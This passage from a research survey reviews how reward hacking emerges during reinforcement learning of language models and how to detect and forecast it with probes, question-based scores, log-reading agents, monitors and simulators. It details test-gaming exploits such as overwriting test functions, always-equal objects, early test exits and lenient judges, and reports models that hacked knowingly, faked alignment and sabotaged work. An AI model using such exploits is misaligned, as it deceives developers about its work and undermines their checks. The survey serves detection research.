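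Chen and colleagues' remedy was a small network that learns to predict the curved path. They applied it after 150 steps and then trained for 100 more. A 7-billion-parameter model reached an average score of 24.2 this way, compared with 24.0 after 400 ordinary steps and 21.6 with Cai and colleagues' method. Wei and colleagues also tried curves in place of a line, but the extra flexibility did not help. A cubic polynomial ruined the model within about 200 steps, and a neural network did about as well as the line.

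### Whether a line could foresee a jump

Reward can jump even if the weights move at a constant speed. In the one-parameter model of a plateau, reward is an S-shaped function of θ, so a steady rise in θ produces a long low stretch and then a steep climb. An engineer should therefore extrapolate the weights and test the resulting model instead of extrapolating the reward curve.

The trouble is that the speed probably isn't constant on a plateau. Wang and colleagues derive the expected motion under the assumption that the weights stay close to where they started. GRPO's average update then points in a nearly fixed direction, set by the starting model's successful responses, and its strength is proportional to

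√(p / (1 − p))

where p is the success rate. Between success rates of 20% and 80%, this factor goes only from 0.5 to 2, which helps to explain the straight lines in ordinary runs. At 0.1% it is about 0.03, at 1% about 0.1, and at 50% it is 1. The same run would therefore speed up more than thirtyfold on its way out of a plateau. With groups of ordinary size the acceleration is stronger still.

The growth law shows how inaccurate a linear forecast can then be. In the earlier example of a run that goes from a 0.1% success rate to 50% in 500 steps, θ rises from −6.9 to −6.2 over the first 250. A line through those two points predicts a success rate of 0.4% at step 500 and reaches 50% near step 2,500. Even at step 447, when the success rate reaches 1%, a line with the current slope predicts that reaching 50% will take another 230 steps, when it actually takes 53. These forecasts correctly predict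 improvement but always place it too late. Optimizers such as Adam, which enlarge small updates, would reduce the error but probably not remove it.

The direction of the weight change may also be wrong. Before the first success, outcome reward doesn't push the weights in any direction. After a handful of successes, the leading direction largely reflects whatever those few rollouts had in common, including features they shared by chance. A KL penalty or a format reward also pushes the weights in some direction, which could easily be the leading one when there are so few successes.

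No one appears to have tried a linear forecast on a run at zero reward. Wei and colleagues' models solved between 48% and 74% of the test problems before training, and the four models in Chen and colleagues' main experiments started with average scores between 12% and 24%, so all of them had plenty of successes to learn from at the first step.

The experiment would take little compute for anyone who has saved checkpoints from a plateau that ended in a jump, such as the one in Sun and colleagues' HAS run. They could extend the weight path from the middle of the plateau by factors of two, five and ten, sample a few thousand attempts from each extrapolated model, and compare the success counts with those of the real checkpoints. In the one-parameter model, extending the first 250 steps fivefold would raise the success rate from 0.2% to about 3%, an increase they could detect with a few hundred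 attempts. Extending a run with random rewards by the same factors would show how much of any increase comes from moving the weights at all. If the success rate didn't increase, the run might still jump later, because extrapolation amplifies the noise along with the drift.

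## Early warnings of reward hacking from questions and activation probes

An engineer who correctly forecasts a jump in reward still doesn't know what will cause it. A checker gives the same reward to a real solution and to an exploit it misses, so both raise the proxy curve in the same way. Researchers have looked for earlier signs of an exploit by questioning the model, reading its activations and searching training logs, but almost all of them studied runs in which reward was already rising.

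### Exploits among the first rewarded rollouts

An exploit that is extremely rare at first can become common during training. *Steering RL Training* describes runs in which Qwen3-4B worked on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The prompt named the function that would test each solution but didn't mention that the model could overwrite it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack the tests this way in 0.09% of attempts. Within about 80 to 100 steps, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run that had no countermeasure. After 200 steps, the model hacked on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but overwrote the function anyway.

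These runs used 256 rollouts per step, so a rate of 0.09% means about one attempt every four steps, or a dozen in the first 50 steps. If the exploit followed the growth law and reached 50% at step 90, it would cross 1% near step 80, so a plot of the hack rate would give about ten steps of warning. A text search for a new definition of the test function would probably find examples in the first ten steps, but only if the engineer had already thought of this exploit. Reading the rewarded rollouts can also reveal exploits that nobody expected.

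Finding mostly honest solutions among the rewarded rollouts is only mildly reassuring. In the simplest example of Moya and colleagues, training favors whichever of two equally rewarded answers starts out more common. Honest solutions outnumbered hacks in the early steps on the LeetCode problems, so by that rule they should have stayed more common. Hacks probably overtook them because the same fake test function works on every problem, while learning to solve one problem helps only a little with the next. Even if 30 sampled rewarded rollouts are all honest, the rule of three still allows up to 10% of rewarded rollouts to be exploits. A single exploit in the sample is reason enough to fix the checker.

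The strict rewards that produce long plateaus may also favor exploits. A program that disables the tests passes all of them at once and gets the full reward, while a real solution that handles nine out of ten test cases gets nothing, though it would have earned partial credit under a less strict reward.

### Asking a model about fixed solutions

Beigi and colleagues tested whether a model can recognize an exploit before it uses exploits often. In their main runs, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competition programming problems. The proxy tests had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test process early, or add a file that changes the test reports.

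At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same problems and submitted solutions and asked it three questions about each. The model saw no test results, scores or earlier reasoning. Two other language models graded every answer from 0 to 5. When the researchers reduced the grades to high or low, the two graders agreed on 94% of audited answers, and their labels matched human labels on 92%.

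| Ability | Question to the model | Step at which the score crossed 0.25 | Lead over sustained hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness assessment | Does this solution solve the problem? | 27 | 137 steps |
| Proxy recognition | Would a limited set of tests accept it, and what might they miss? | 47 | 117 steps |
| Exploit reasoning | Is there a concrete way it could pass such tests but fail the task? | 103 | 61 steps |

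Beigi and colleagues counted hacking as sustained once at least 25% of the model's own solutions were hacks at two evaluations in a row. This happened near step 164.

The score for judging whether a program is correct rises earliest, at step 27, but it is the least useful warning. Honest training should also raise it, so the rise doesn't suggest that hacking is coming. Exploit reasoning is more specific to hacking, but a model that had only become better at reviewing code would also improve at it.

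The researchers therefore combined the three scores by measuring the share of a fixed set of known hacks for which the model gave high-scoring answers (4 or 5) to all three questions. This share crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. They chose 0.35 after seeing the results, although the share also crossed nearby thresholds before sustained hacking.

### Whether the score adds to the current hack rate

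Beigi and colleagues tested whether the combined score improves predictions of later hacking over using the current hack rate alone. They took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, sorted them by both measures, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
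| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

*Each cell gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.*

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high score reached 37%, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score. This is the best evidence that questions can reveal a problem before the model's behavior does.

The "under 5%" row groups checkpoints that hack 0.1% of the time with checkpoints that hack 4.9% of the time, though the latter are much closer to a jump. A finer measurement of the hack rate might therefore explain part of the difference between 5% and 37%.

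The other weakness is that the checkpoints from "before sustained hacking" come only from runs that later hacked. In such runs, high-scoring checkpoints tend to come later, and so closer to the onset. A forecast based only on the number of completed steps might do nearly as well, but the table does not control for that. The table also can't show how often high scores appear in runs that never hack. The closest to a clean run was that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which finished with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%.

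Individual hacks also appeared long before the score rose. On one problem that the paper follows through training, the model solved the task honestly at step 20, but at step 40 it submitted an object that compares as equal to anything. It first reasoned that this was a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that it had not solved the problem and wrote, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." Running the complete tests on rewarded solutions at step 40 could have exposed this exploit 84 steps before the combined score crossed 0.35. This check requires a trustworthy second set of tests, and an engineer would have to run it on only a few solutions during a plateau but on a great many in a run that is already earning reward.

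### Recognizing an exploit and using it

A high score shows that the model can explain how a hack works when asked, but not that it will hack. To demonstrate the difference, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model at step 180, when the hack rate was about 40% and the combined score was 0.74, and continued training each copy with a different reward.

With the gold reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score barely changed and ended at 0.71. An alarm based on the score would have kept sounding. But the high score did reflect a remaining risk. When the researchers restored the faulty tests after 80 steps of gold reward, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. With random rewards, the score fell to about 0.15 over 70 steps.

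Other copies of the model continued training with two of the three loopholes closed. They switched to the exploit that still worked, which made up 85–91% of their hacks. Their answers about that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before they began using it more. An engineer who closes one loophole therefore has reason to keep asking the model about others, but can ask only about loopholes that someone has already thought of.

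The score is also a poor guide to how much different models will hack. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions had the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time. In all three model families tested at 7 to 8 billion parameters, the instruction-trained version scored higher than the base version. A more capable model might explain all three loopholes perfectly before training starts, so its score could not rise during training.

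About 32.7% of the exploit reasoning in the model's answers to the questions was missing from the chain of thought it had written with its solutions. The model was not necessarily hiding this reasoning, since it may not have considered a way to pass the tests without solving the task until it was asked for one directly in the third question.

The reward in these runs gave partial credit and was rising, so the 40-step lead does not carry over to a plateau. One round of questions is enough as long as every group fails and the weights don't change. Repeating the questions after the first few informative groups would show whether those updates had changed anything, but nobody has measured how long before a jump in reward the answers would change.

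### Activations before the answer

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the three abilities in the model's activations, which they recorded at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. For each ability, they subtracted the average activation before low-scoring answers from the average before high-scoring ones. The difference is a direction, and a checkpoint's score is how far its activations extend along it.

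On held-out examples, the directions predicted high-scoring answers with an AUROC of 0.86 for correctness assessment, 0.90 for proxy recognition and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. During training, the directions crossed their thresholds near steps 22, 43 and 96, four to seven steps before the answers crossed theirs. This lead is small for a method that requires access to the model's activations, and it could change with different thresholds.

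The researchers calculated the directions at step 200, when the run had already been hacking for some time, and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so an engineer at step 96 would not have had them. Directions from a previous run might work, but the researchers didn't test this.

The directions seem to contribute to hacking. Removing all three from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and left accuracy on separate coding tasks almost unchanged, at 59% compared with 61%. It also increased ordinary failures, so the model did not simply replace its hacks with correct solutions.

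### Finding the onset in training logs

Some detectors need only the log of prompts, outputs and scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on runs where a language model graded each output against a list of criteria. They biased this grader by adding a bonus to any output with a certain feature, such as praise for its own quality. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged.

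Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings in which it was trained. Onset means the first step at which both the gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature crossed set thresholds. To reduce the effect of any one choice of thresholds, onset was taken as the most common result across 12 pairs.

The detector was a language model agent that could read selected steps, run its own analyses and test hypotheses. It saw the biased score but not the unbiased one, and nobody told it which feature earned the bonus.

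| Training task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions, set format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health, friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |

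The agent's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format run, in which the habit spread gradually and the onset fell anywhere from step 301 to 443, depending on the threshold. A simpler monitor that read the chain of thought at 16 evenly spaced steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

The agent searched complete logs after training had ended, so its estimates gave no advance warning. An estimate of step 454 for an onset at step 460 is a six-step error and doesn't show that the agent would have raised an alarm at step 454. Wang and colleagues also tested the agent only on the six runs with reward hacking, though they could have used the other two to test for false alarms.

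The odds ratio in the table is closer to an early warning. It divides the odds that a successful output has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value above 1 means the feature and real success tend to occur together. Hacking began after step 300 in the three runs with the lowest values and by step 116 in the other three. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a shortcut along with good work when the two often appear in the same output.

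An engineer can calculate the ratio before hacking starts, but only for a feature they already suspect. Six runs are too few to set a threshold. The ratio is undefined on a zero-reward plateau because there are no successful outputs.

The agent's search method is useful for people too. The successful searches sampled the whole run, found a suspicious behavior, measured its frequency at several steps, and then looked closely at the stretch where it became more frequent. In an earlier trial, one agent compared only the first and last checkpoints. It correctly reported hacking but put the onset at step 631, although the hacking had begun near step 116.

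### Monitors that read activations during generation

Another group of methods scores each response while the model is writing it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. For each model, they used a sparse autoencoder to turn activations into features, then trained a linear classifier to tell which adapter had produced them. The monitor averaged the classifier's score over the response.

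They then tested it on unseen adapters whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. They scored it against GPT-4o's labels using F1, which combines missed hacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With 5% hacking examples, F1 was 0.76 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.91 for Falcon. They do not report false alarms separately.

The timing of the signal within a response depended on the model. Llama's scores were highest early in its reasoning, while Qwen's rose toward the end, so a rule that stops a response after its first 100 tokens might work for one and fail for the other. Wilhelm and colleagues compared finished adapters, so their results don't show how many training steps of warning the signal would give. An adapter trained on data with 5% hacking examples also differs from an early checkpoint of a run that will later hack.

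In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor before the model had learned to hack. Their starting model, GPT-OSS-20B, hacked in 5 of 1,995 responses. They had another language model write roughly 1,000 responses to programming problems. About half used an exploit, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter never mentioned one. They ran these responses through GPT-OSS-20B, recorded its activations, and trained a small network on those activations to recognize passages that adopt an exploit.

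They then applied the unchanged monitor to a version of the same model that had gone through 360 steps of reinforcement learning and hacked in about half of its responses. The monitor flagged all 278 hacked responses in a test set of 553, along with 14 of the 275 others, a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. Ten of those 14 contained passages about exploits. In one of those ten, the model decided on an exploit, but the response ended before it wrote any code.

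This result is closer to what an engineer needs, since the monitor could be ready before a run starts. But the prompt described all three loopholes and told the model not to use them, and the written examples covered the same three. The test therefore doesn't show whether the monitor would recognize an unfamiliar exploit.

On a plateau, a 5.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 39 false alarms in a step of 768 rollouts, probably far more than the number of real hacks. The rate might be lower for a model that rarely thinks about exploits. Applying the monitor only to rewarded rollouts would remove most false alarms, but those rollouts would be few enough to read without the monitor.

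Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that activations began to shift toward patterns associated with hacking before the first passage labeled as hacking. This lead is also measured in tokens. They did not report how the monitor performed at checkpoints between the start and step 360, where it might have detected the first few hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training does not guarantee its accuracy once it affects the reward, so anyone who uses a monitor to adjust rewards should keep testing it.

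### When a simple check works as well

A probe adds little if a hack is obvious in the output. In an informal experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, learned to work out arithmetic expressions. A bug planted in the checker made it also accept the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never discovered this by itself. The experimenter then printed that wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, included an example that copied the hint, and made the expressions longer. Within about five steps, the model was copying the hint every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

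A linear probe on the model's activations separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But checking whether the answer matched the hint separated them perfectly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance.

The experimenter then required at least four lines of working, to try to produce a hack that would be harder to see. The model instead learned to do the arithmetic, and its true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, although it could have written plausible steps and still copied the hint. Each of these results comes from a single run, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

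The same limitation applies to part of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result. They labeled a response as hacked if its final answer matched fixed text patterns for the three exploits, so those patterns would by definition find all 278 hacked responses with no false alarms. An activation monitor can improve on the patterns only where they fail, for example when a response settles on an exploit but ends before the code.

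The arithmetic probe and the Beigi and colleagues probes both read activations before an answer, but they had different tasks, so the near-chance result before writing in the arithmetic experiment is compatible with the AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for the Beigi and colleagues probes. The arithmetic probe had to predict whether the model would copy the hint, which sampling had not yet settled. Beigi and colleagues put a finished solution in the prompt, and their probes measured how the model was assessing it. A probe can read a model's assessment of a given exploit from its activations even when it can't predict the model's next choice.

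*Steering RL Training* suggests that probes may detect precursors of reward hacking. When a probe's verdicts determined penalties during training, none of the three runs learned to hack, even though the probe classified only 80% of rollouts correctly. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate and made random errors, one of three runs learned to hack. Three runs of each kind are too few to tell whether the probe was detecting precursors.

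A probe should be compared with the easiest check available. For a known exploit in code, that might be a text search. A second set of tests, if one exists, can catch any rewarded program that fails it, including one that uses an unfamiliar exploit. Probes and questions are more likely to help when the output is hard to check, or when the model can already recognize an exploit but hasn't started using it.

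### Misalignment that appears with hacking

Learning to hack can change a model's behavior well beyond the training task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that as models learned to exploit the tests in programming tasks, they also began to pretend to share their developers' aims, describe harmful goals and sabotage other work. *Steering RL Training* notes two measures that limited this spread in Anthropic's experiments. One was to penalize hacks that a fully accurate monitor detected. The other was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, so that it would not learn to associate hacking with breaking rules.

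Beigi and colleagues looked for the same effect by asking their checkpoints questions unrelated to programming. The rate of misaligned answers rose with the combined score from the exploit questions, which accounted for 77% of the variation in that rate between checkpoints. Both increased during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The combined score rose about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. Counting from the score's crossing near step 124, the misaligned answers increased near step 169, just after sustained hacking began.

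General misalignment questions would therefore have given no earlier warning than the hack rate in that run. They are more useful after the hack rate jumps, when an engineer has found an exploit and must choose a checkpoint to return to. The last checkpoint before the rise may not be early enough, since the model may already have learned how the exploit works. The return to hacking within 22 steps shows how quickly such a model can resume if the loophole is still open.

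## Forecasting onset from earlier and smaller runs

By questioning their model, Beigi and colleagues got about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking, but only after training had begun. An engineer with records of similar runs can try to forecast the onset before a new run starts, by learning from the old runs how behavior changes and then simulating the new one. Chance affects when a model first produces a rare behavior, so the forecast has to be a range of likely steps.

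In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built such a simulator for reward hacking in programming tasks. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

### How the simulator works

For each training prompt, SimHack stores the probabilities that the model solves the problem, hacks, or does something else. It doesn't generate text or train a model. In most of the experiments, the starting probabilities come from 1,024 attempts at each prompt before training.

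The simulator then takes the prompts scheduled for the next step and samples each rollout's behavior from the stored probabilities. It computes advantages for the rollouts, much as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those not in the step. The forecast is the spread of onset steps across 100 repetitions of the simulation.

The simulator's update rule is fitted to logs from real runs, called reference runs. The fitted weights measure how strongly a rewarded hack on one prompt raises the odds of hacking on that prompt and on each of the others. Correct solutions have separate weights.

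Suppose that on prompt A the model is correct 10% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and fails the other 89%. A step draws 16 rollouts from A: one correct, one hack and 14 failures. The checker rewards both the hack and the correct solution, so the mean reward is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331, and each of the two gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or 2.65. Dividing by the 16 rollouts gives a signal of 0.165 from each.

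Now suppose the fitted weights on A are 2 from correct solutions to correct solutions, 4 from hacks to hacks, and zero between the two. The odds of each behavior relative to "something else" become

correct: (0.10 / 0.89) × e^(2 × 0.165) = 0.1563

hacking: (0.01 / 0.89) × e^(4 × 0.165) = 0.0217

Dividing by the total, 1 + 0.1563 + 0.0217, gives new probabilities of 13.3% for a correct solution and 1.8% for a hack. The probability of a hack nearly doubled, while that of a correct solution rose by a third, even though both earned the same reward.

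The hack can also change the hack rate on prompt B, which was not in the step. If the weight from hacks on A to hacks on B is 3, the odds of a hack on B grow by a factor of e^(3 × 0.165), or 1.64, which raises the hack rate from 0.1% to 0.16%.

The full version also rescales the changes each prompt has accumulated and carries part of each update over to later steps. As in GRPO, a group in which every rollout fails adds nothing, so simulated plateaus arise the same way as real ones.

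### Forecasts compared with real runs

Deng and colleagues collected 325 GRPO runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The tasks were LeetCode problems with one of two loopholes. In the first, the model could overwrite the function that tested its solution. In the second, the prompt showed example tests, and the model could write code that only returned their expected outputs. A correct solution that also tampered with the tests counted as a hack, so onset comes earlier than it would if only wrong solutions counted.

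The main test used SimHack, fitted to ten runs of the small model with the same settings, to forecast the median onset of the larger model under eight training recipes. Each recipe was run ten times. The comparison used five of the ten runs to predict the median of the other five, with results averaged over 100 random splits.

| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
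|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random prompt order, first shuffle | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random prompt order, second shuffle | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zeros probably mean that no run with the lower learning rate reached 50% hacking before training ended, since the study records the last step as the onset for such runs. Without the lower learning rate recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. Across all eight recipes, the rank correlation between forecast and actual onset was 0.85 for SimHack and 0.67 for the five real runs.

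The 23.5% figure shows how much onset varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. It also makes real runs look worse in the comparison than they are. When ten runs are split into halves, the averages of the two halves are equally far from the overall average, on opposite sides. A forecast that matched the overall average exactly would therefore have half the error of the five real runs. This relationship is only approximate for medians, but it suggests that 11.3% is about as low an error as this test allows.

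SimHack's advantage was much smaller for early onsets. An engineer who wants to stop a run before hacking takes over needs a forecast of the 20th percentile of onset, the step that 80% of runs pass without reaching onset. On a score that penalizes late forecasts of this step more than early ones, SimHack averaged 7.9% and the five real runs averaged 8.3%.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 hours each. However, sampling 1,024 attempts at each of 992 prompts takes about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as a 200-step run with 256 rollouts per step. An engineer needs to do this sampling only once for each starting model, so the method is worthwhile mainly when there are many recipes to compare.

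### The initial hack rate as a predictor

Deng and colleagues found that a much simpler predictor, how often the model hacks before training, does not determine the onset by itself. One of their starting models hacked more often than another but took substantially longer to reach a 50% hacking rate, and the same starting model had very different onsets under different recipes.

They were responding to a claim by Jessica Li in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Li trained Llama-3.2-1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run.

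| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, as the growth law predicts, but the wait was not exactly inversely proportional to the initial rate. If it had been, "midnight" would have needed about 9 steps, since "copper" needed 45. The lowest rates are also very uncertain. All six initial rates are multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

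Li also found that the initial rate is not enough to forecast onset. In another set of runs, the secret word was always "silver", but the difficulty of the visible task varied. With seven requirements and partial credit, half the responses contained "silver" at step 77. When the model had to meet every requirement to earn the visible reward, that reward stayed near zero, and half the responses contained "silver" at step 38. Because the visible reward barely differed between responses, the hidden word determined nearly all of the advantage. This suggests that a plateau on the real task can speed up a hack that earns its own reward.

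Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, help to reconcile the two positions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and used other language models to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a lone curly bracket. For each kind of nonsense answer, they calculated its exposure, which is the number of rollouts per step times the model's chance of writing it times the judge's chance of accepting it. With 256 rollouts, a 3% chance of writing it and a 60% chance of acceptance, exposure is 4.6 rewarded answers per step.

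In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six runs, and the model's initial rate alone in two. Onset, defined here as a sustained rise of at least five percentage points, had a rank correlation of −0.84 with exposure and −0.51 with the initial rate. The initial rate therefore helps forecast onset, but an engineer also has to know how often the behavior earns a reward.

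Each winning exploit had earned 234 to 804 rewards before onset, which fits the link Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found between successes and take-off. Lyu and colleagues recorded forecasts for six later runs before training them. All six onsets fell inside the predicted 90% range, but earlier than its center.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained one of these exploits, so the researchers first added them to a round of supervised training. Exploits then became common only on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Honest answers fail more often on such problems, so an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy ones.

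Comparisons between models are less reliable. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files that tested the answer. After supervised training on examples of which 1.2% were hacks, all the models started reinforcement learning with a hack rate near zero. The rate then peaked at 80–90% in two Qwen models (7 and 8 billion parameters) but stayed near zero throughout in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Within a single model, hacking generally began earlier when the supervised data contained more examples of it.

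### Prompt order and rollout count

SimHack can also help an engineer choose between training recipes. Deng and colleagues simulated a range of prompt orders, picked four hand-designed ones that were forecast to reach onset late, and ran them alongside four standard orders. On average, the chosen four reached onset 96.6% later than the standard orders. Models trained on them also solved 4.7% more problems honestly before onset (in relative terms), which may be partly because they had more steps of honest training. The researchers did not run the hand-designed orders that the simulator ranked poorly, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using the forecasts and how much from the hand-designed orders themselves.

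Starting with easy prompts, a common way to get past zero reward, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard prompts come late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the hacks.

Hacking also started at an earlier step when there were more rollouts per prompt. Each step still used 16 prompts, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt quadrupled the number of rollouts per step. Hacking that starts at an earlier step therefore may not start after fewer rollouts. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where the number of rollouts per step was fixed, very large groups made take-off less likely.

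### What the forecast depends on

SimHack fits separate weights for each prompt, so the simulator can't forecast a run on new prompts. It also needs a detector that can already label hacks in the reference runs. If the larger model finds an exploit that the smaller one never used, the simulator has no category for it except "something else".

Hacks may also spread between prompts differently in different model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a tendency to hack spreads across coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen3 models. All of SimHack's reference and target runs used Qwen3, so its accuracy on other model families is unknown.

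### Forecasting a jump in honest success

The simulator tracks correct solutions, so it could in principle forecast when they will reach 50%. Deng and colleagues compared simulated and real accuracy for the eight prompt orders, but the model could already solve some of the problems they used.

On a plateau, the main obstacle to forecasting onset is estimating the initial success rate. After 1,024 failures on a prompt, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. SimHack replaces a measured rate of zero with a small positive number. The wait before onset depends so strongly on the starting rate that the forecast would mostly reflect this arbitrary choice, unless successes on other prompts raise the success rate on this one.

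Smaller reference models reduce the compute the method needs, but they are also less likely to succeed on hard problems. If reward doesn't jump in any of the reference runs, their logs contain no examples of correct solutions becoming more common. An engineer could instead use earlier runs of the same model on the same problems, including some that began with a warm-up. But SimHack represents the model only by the probability of each behavior and how those probabilities have recently changed. If the model can learn parts of a solution before it succeeds, the simulator would not capture that progress and would tend to forecast the jump too late.

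Researchers could test these forecasts by repeating runs on DELTA's HAS puzzles, fitting the simulator to half of the runs, and checking it against the rest. The same runs would help to test entropy as a warning. With about 20 random seeds, researchers could also measure how much plateau length varies by chance, which they can't do from a single published run.

### Fitting a curve to the reward

A more common way to forecast a run is to fit a curve to its early rewards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses

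R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the success rate on held-out problems, C is the computing time used so far, R₀ is the initial success rate and A is the ceiling. The run makes half of its total gain by C_mid, and B sets how steep the rise is. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 0.645. A fit to all 100,000 hours put it at 0.655, within the 0.02 margin of error that the study estimated from three repeated runs.

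Reward in these runs climbed quickly from the beginning. The fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, including any early plateau, partly because less stable runs often level off early or stray from the curve.

Early data also can't determine the ceiling. When C is far below C_mid and R₀ is zero, the formula reduces to about A(C / C_mid)^B, so a high ceiling reached late looks the same as a low ceiling reached early. With B = 2 and compute measured in steps, a ceiling of 60% with a midpoint at step 2,000 gives a success rate of 0.59% at step 200, while a ceiling of 15% with a midpoint at step 1,000 gives 0.58%. By step 4,000, the two curves reach 48% and 14%.

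Jumps are also much steeper than these curves. A curve that rose from 1% at step 447 to 50% at step 500, as in the growth-law example, would have a B of about 41, compared with about 1.7 for the 8-billion-parameter run.

Even when reward is rising, the choice of curve affects the forecast. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to each of two runs up to step 200, one using this formula and one using a simpler formula in which reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The curves were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. When training continued to step 350, one run stayed closer to the simpler curve and the other leveled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. The paper also proves that both formulas approximate a simplified model of training, but only over a limited range of compute. *Understanding Reasoning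 from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise uses the logarithmic formula only for the part of a run before reward levels off.

Other studies forecast from one model to another. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics. This kind of forecast doesn't need reward data from the new run, but it assumes the large model will improve as smoothly as the small ones did. Extrapolating weights, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids fitting the reward curve but still needs a run that is already learning.

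Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested forecasts on two video games, where average score did not rise smoothly and extrapolated poorly. They got better forecasts from Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players, which they calculated by counting which of two trained agents scored higher on the same level. In one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. They link this to the interference between tasks that Schaul and colleagues described, and argue that not every reinforcement learning task has a scaling law. Elo ratings can't improve a forecast on a zero-reward plateau, because two checkpoints that fail every problem tie on all of them.
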